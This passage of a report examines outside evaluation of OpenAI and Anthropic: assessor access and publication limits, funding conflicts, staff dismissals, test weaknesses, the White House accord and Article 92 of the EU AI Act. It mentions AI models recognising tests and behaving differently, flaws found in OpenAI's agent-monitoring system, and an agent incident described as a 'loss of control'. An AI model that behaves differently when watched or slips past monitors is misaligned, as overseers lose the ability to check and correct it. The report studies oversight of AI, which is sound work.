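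| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Whatever Anthropic did not veto or redact. It used neither power |
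| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, at the level of an employee | Its own findings, with no veto. Anthropic can have certain kinds of information removed, and METR can describe the removals |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Selected models, tests and results, and approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

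Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes, mostly in wording, and didn't alter any of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a veto can influence what reviewers write even if it is never used. METR expects later work with Anthropic to have different terms.

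Because of the restriction on Transluce, the public might not hear of a serious flaw in the tests of a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees talk to one another. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

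OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says it is sharing material including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more than outsiders usually get when they test a model before release. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

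METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests what outside evaluation could add. METR spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. But the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning.

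### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This arrangement conflicts with the open letter's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the developer. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Nobody has shown that it has affected Accenture's work, but if Accenture's findings embarrassed Anthropic, it could lose its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

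Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves. METR has disclosed that its free use of AI companies' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with other employees of those companies.

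Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence, but thezvi thinks the agreement looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside assessment. That distinction affects the agreement's value to the public, but not its usefulness to OpenAI's engineers.

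Apollo Research excludes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Such a rule addresses individuals' shareholdings, but not the evaluating organisation's wish to be invited back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Its spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

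OpenAI disputed this, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was about to finalise contracts with them. It announced the four agreements the following month.

According to thezvi, all three had worked on safety and been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. After the November announcement, they argued that its terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

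The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Without knowing what the employees shared, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI would have applied it the same way to a leak unrelated to safety.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives similarly worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators, but does not explicitly mention protecting the employees who talk to them. A written rule that staff may discuss anything relevant to an assessment with the evaluators would provide much of this protection, especially if someone outside the company decided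 disputed cases.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it adds another obstacle by giving OpenAI a say over information that has no other source. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

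### Small teams and immature tests

Anthropic compared METR's team of researchers at the company to the examiners who work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

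More money may not quickly fix the shortage of evaluators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and NPR puts the field at a few dozen organisations. Evaluators can use AI models to do some of the reading, but Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, described the models' results in that investigation as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

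Checking narrow claims partly answers Krell's objection. Six people can't read everything an AI developer produces, but they can compare two lists of agents or plant a few dozen faults. The objection is much stronger against a general verdict that a developer is safe, which no team of that size could support.

Critics also doubt the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results generalize much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the people behind *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, said the problem gets worse when evaluators test groups of agents rather than single models.

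A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, to the company's surprise, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how often a model would misbehave.

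Evaluators with more access can examine records of real internal work instead of relying on invented tasks. The model has less reason to suspect a test during real work, which is a reason to grant that access. But the records cover only what has happened so far, and the model may not yet have had an opportunity to do something dangerous.

### Confidentiality and the developer's influence

Developers worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to their rivals. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how OpenAI handled this during the July pilot. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, both worked under escort, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building. This example fits Charnock and colleagues' argument that embedding evaluators can make deep access more secure.

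Protecting what evaluators publish is harder. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, and the public got a summary. Some secrecy was justified, because a full account of the weaknesses could have helped an agent or an outside attacker exploit them. Delaying publication would often be enough, since there would be less reason to keep the details of a flaw secret once OpenAI had fixed it and the evaluators had confirmed the repair.

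Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have probably overlapped with those of the people they assess. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have the same difficulty. Using several evaluators helps if they have different funders and can publish their disagreements, but not if they all rely on documents that one developer selected.

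Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate the terms of an outside evaluation because an evaluator who refuses those terms gets no access. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and each company chooses its own auditor. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, but it did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access.

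Some campaigners want a stronger version of this arrangement. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted legislation for "independent verification organisations" that would check AI companies' work. These bodies would be less independent in practice if developers could choose among them, because one that gave failing verdicts might lose its customers.

The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. However, it gives the European Commission powers that no voluntary evaluator has. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents do not show whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access to the model, including its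 source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

| | White House accord | Article 92 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The Commission |
| What the evaluator examines | The developer's safety practices | Whether a model complies with the Act, or the systemic risks it poses |
| Whether an evaluation has to happen | The developer has promised one | The Commission decides case by case |
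| If the developer refuses access | No legal penalty | The Commission can impose a fine |

The Commission's powers would have removed several obstacles that evaluators met at OpenAI, but those powers are meant for particular investigations, not for the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The Act also mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so it may not apply to a model used only for internal research.

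In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the court can order OpenAI to produce internal records, possibly including some that its assessors were not allowed to see. OpenAI would be producing them long after anyone could have used them to stop the agents.
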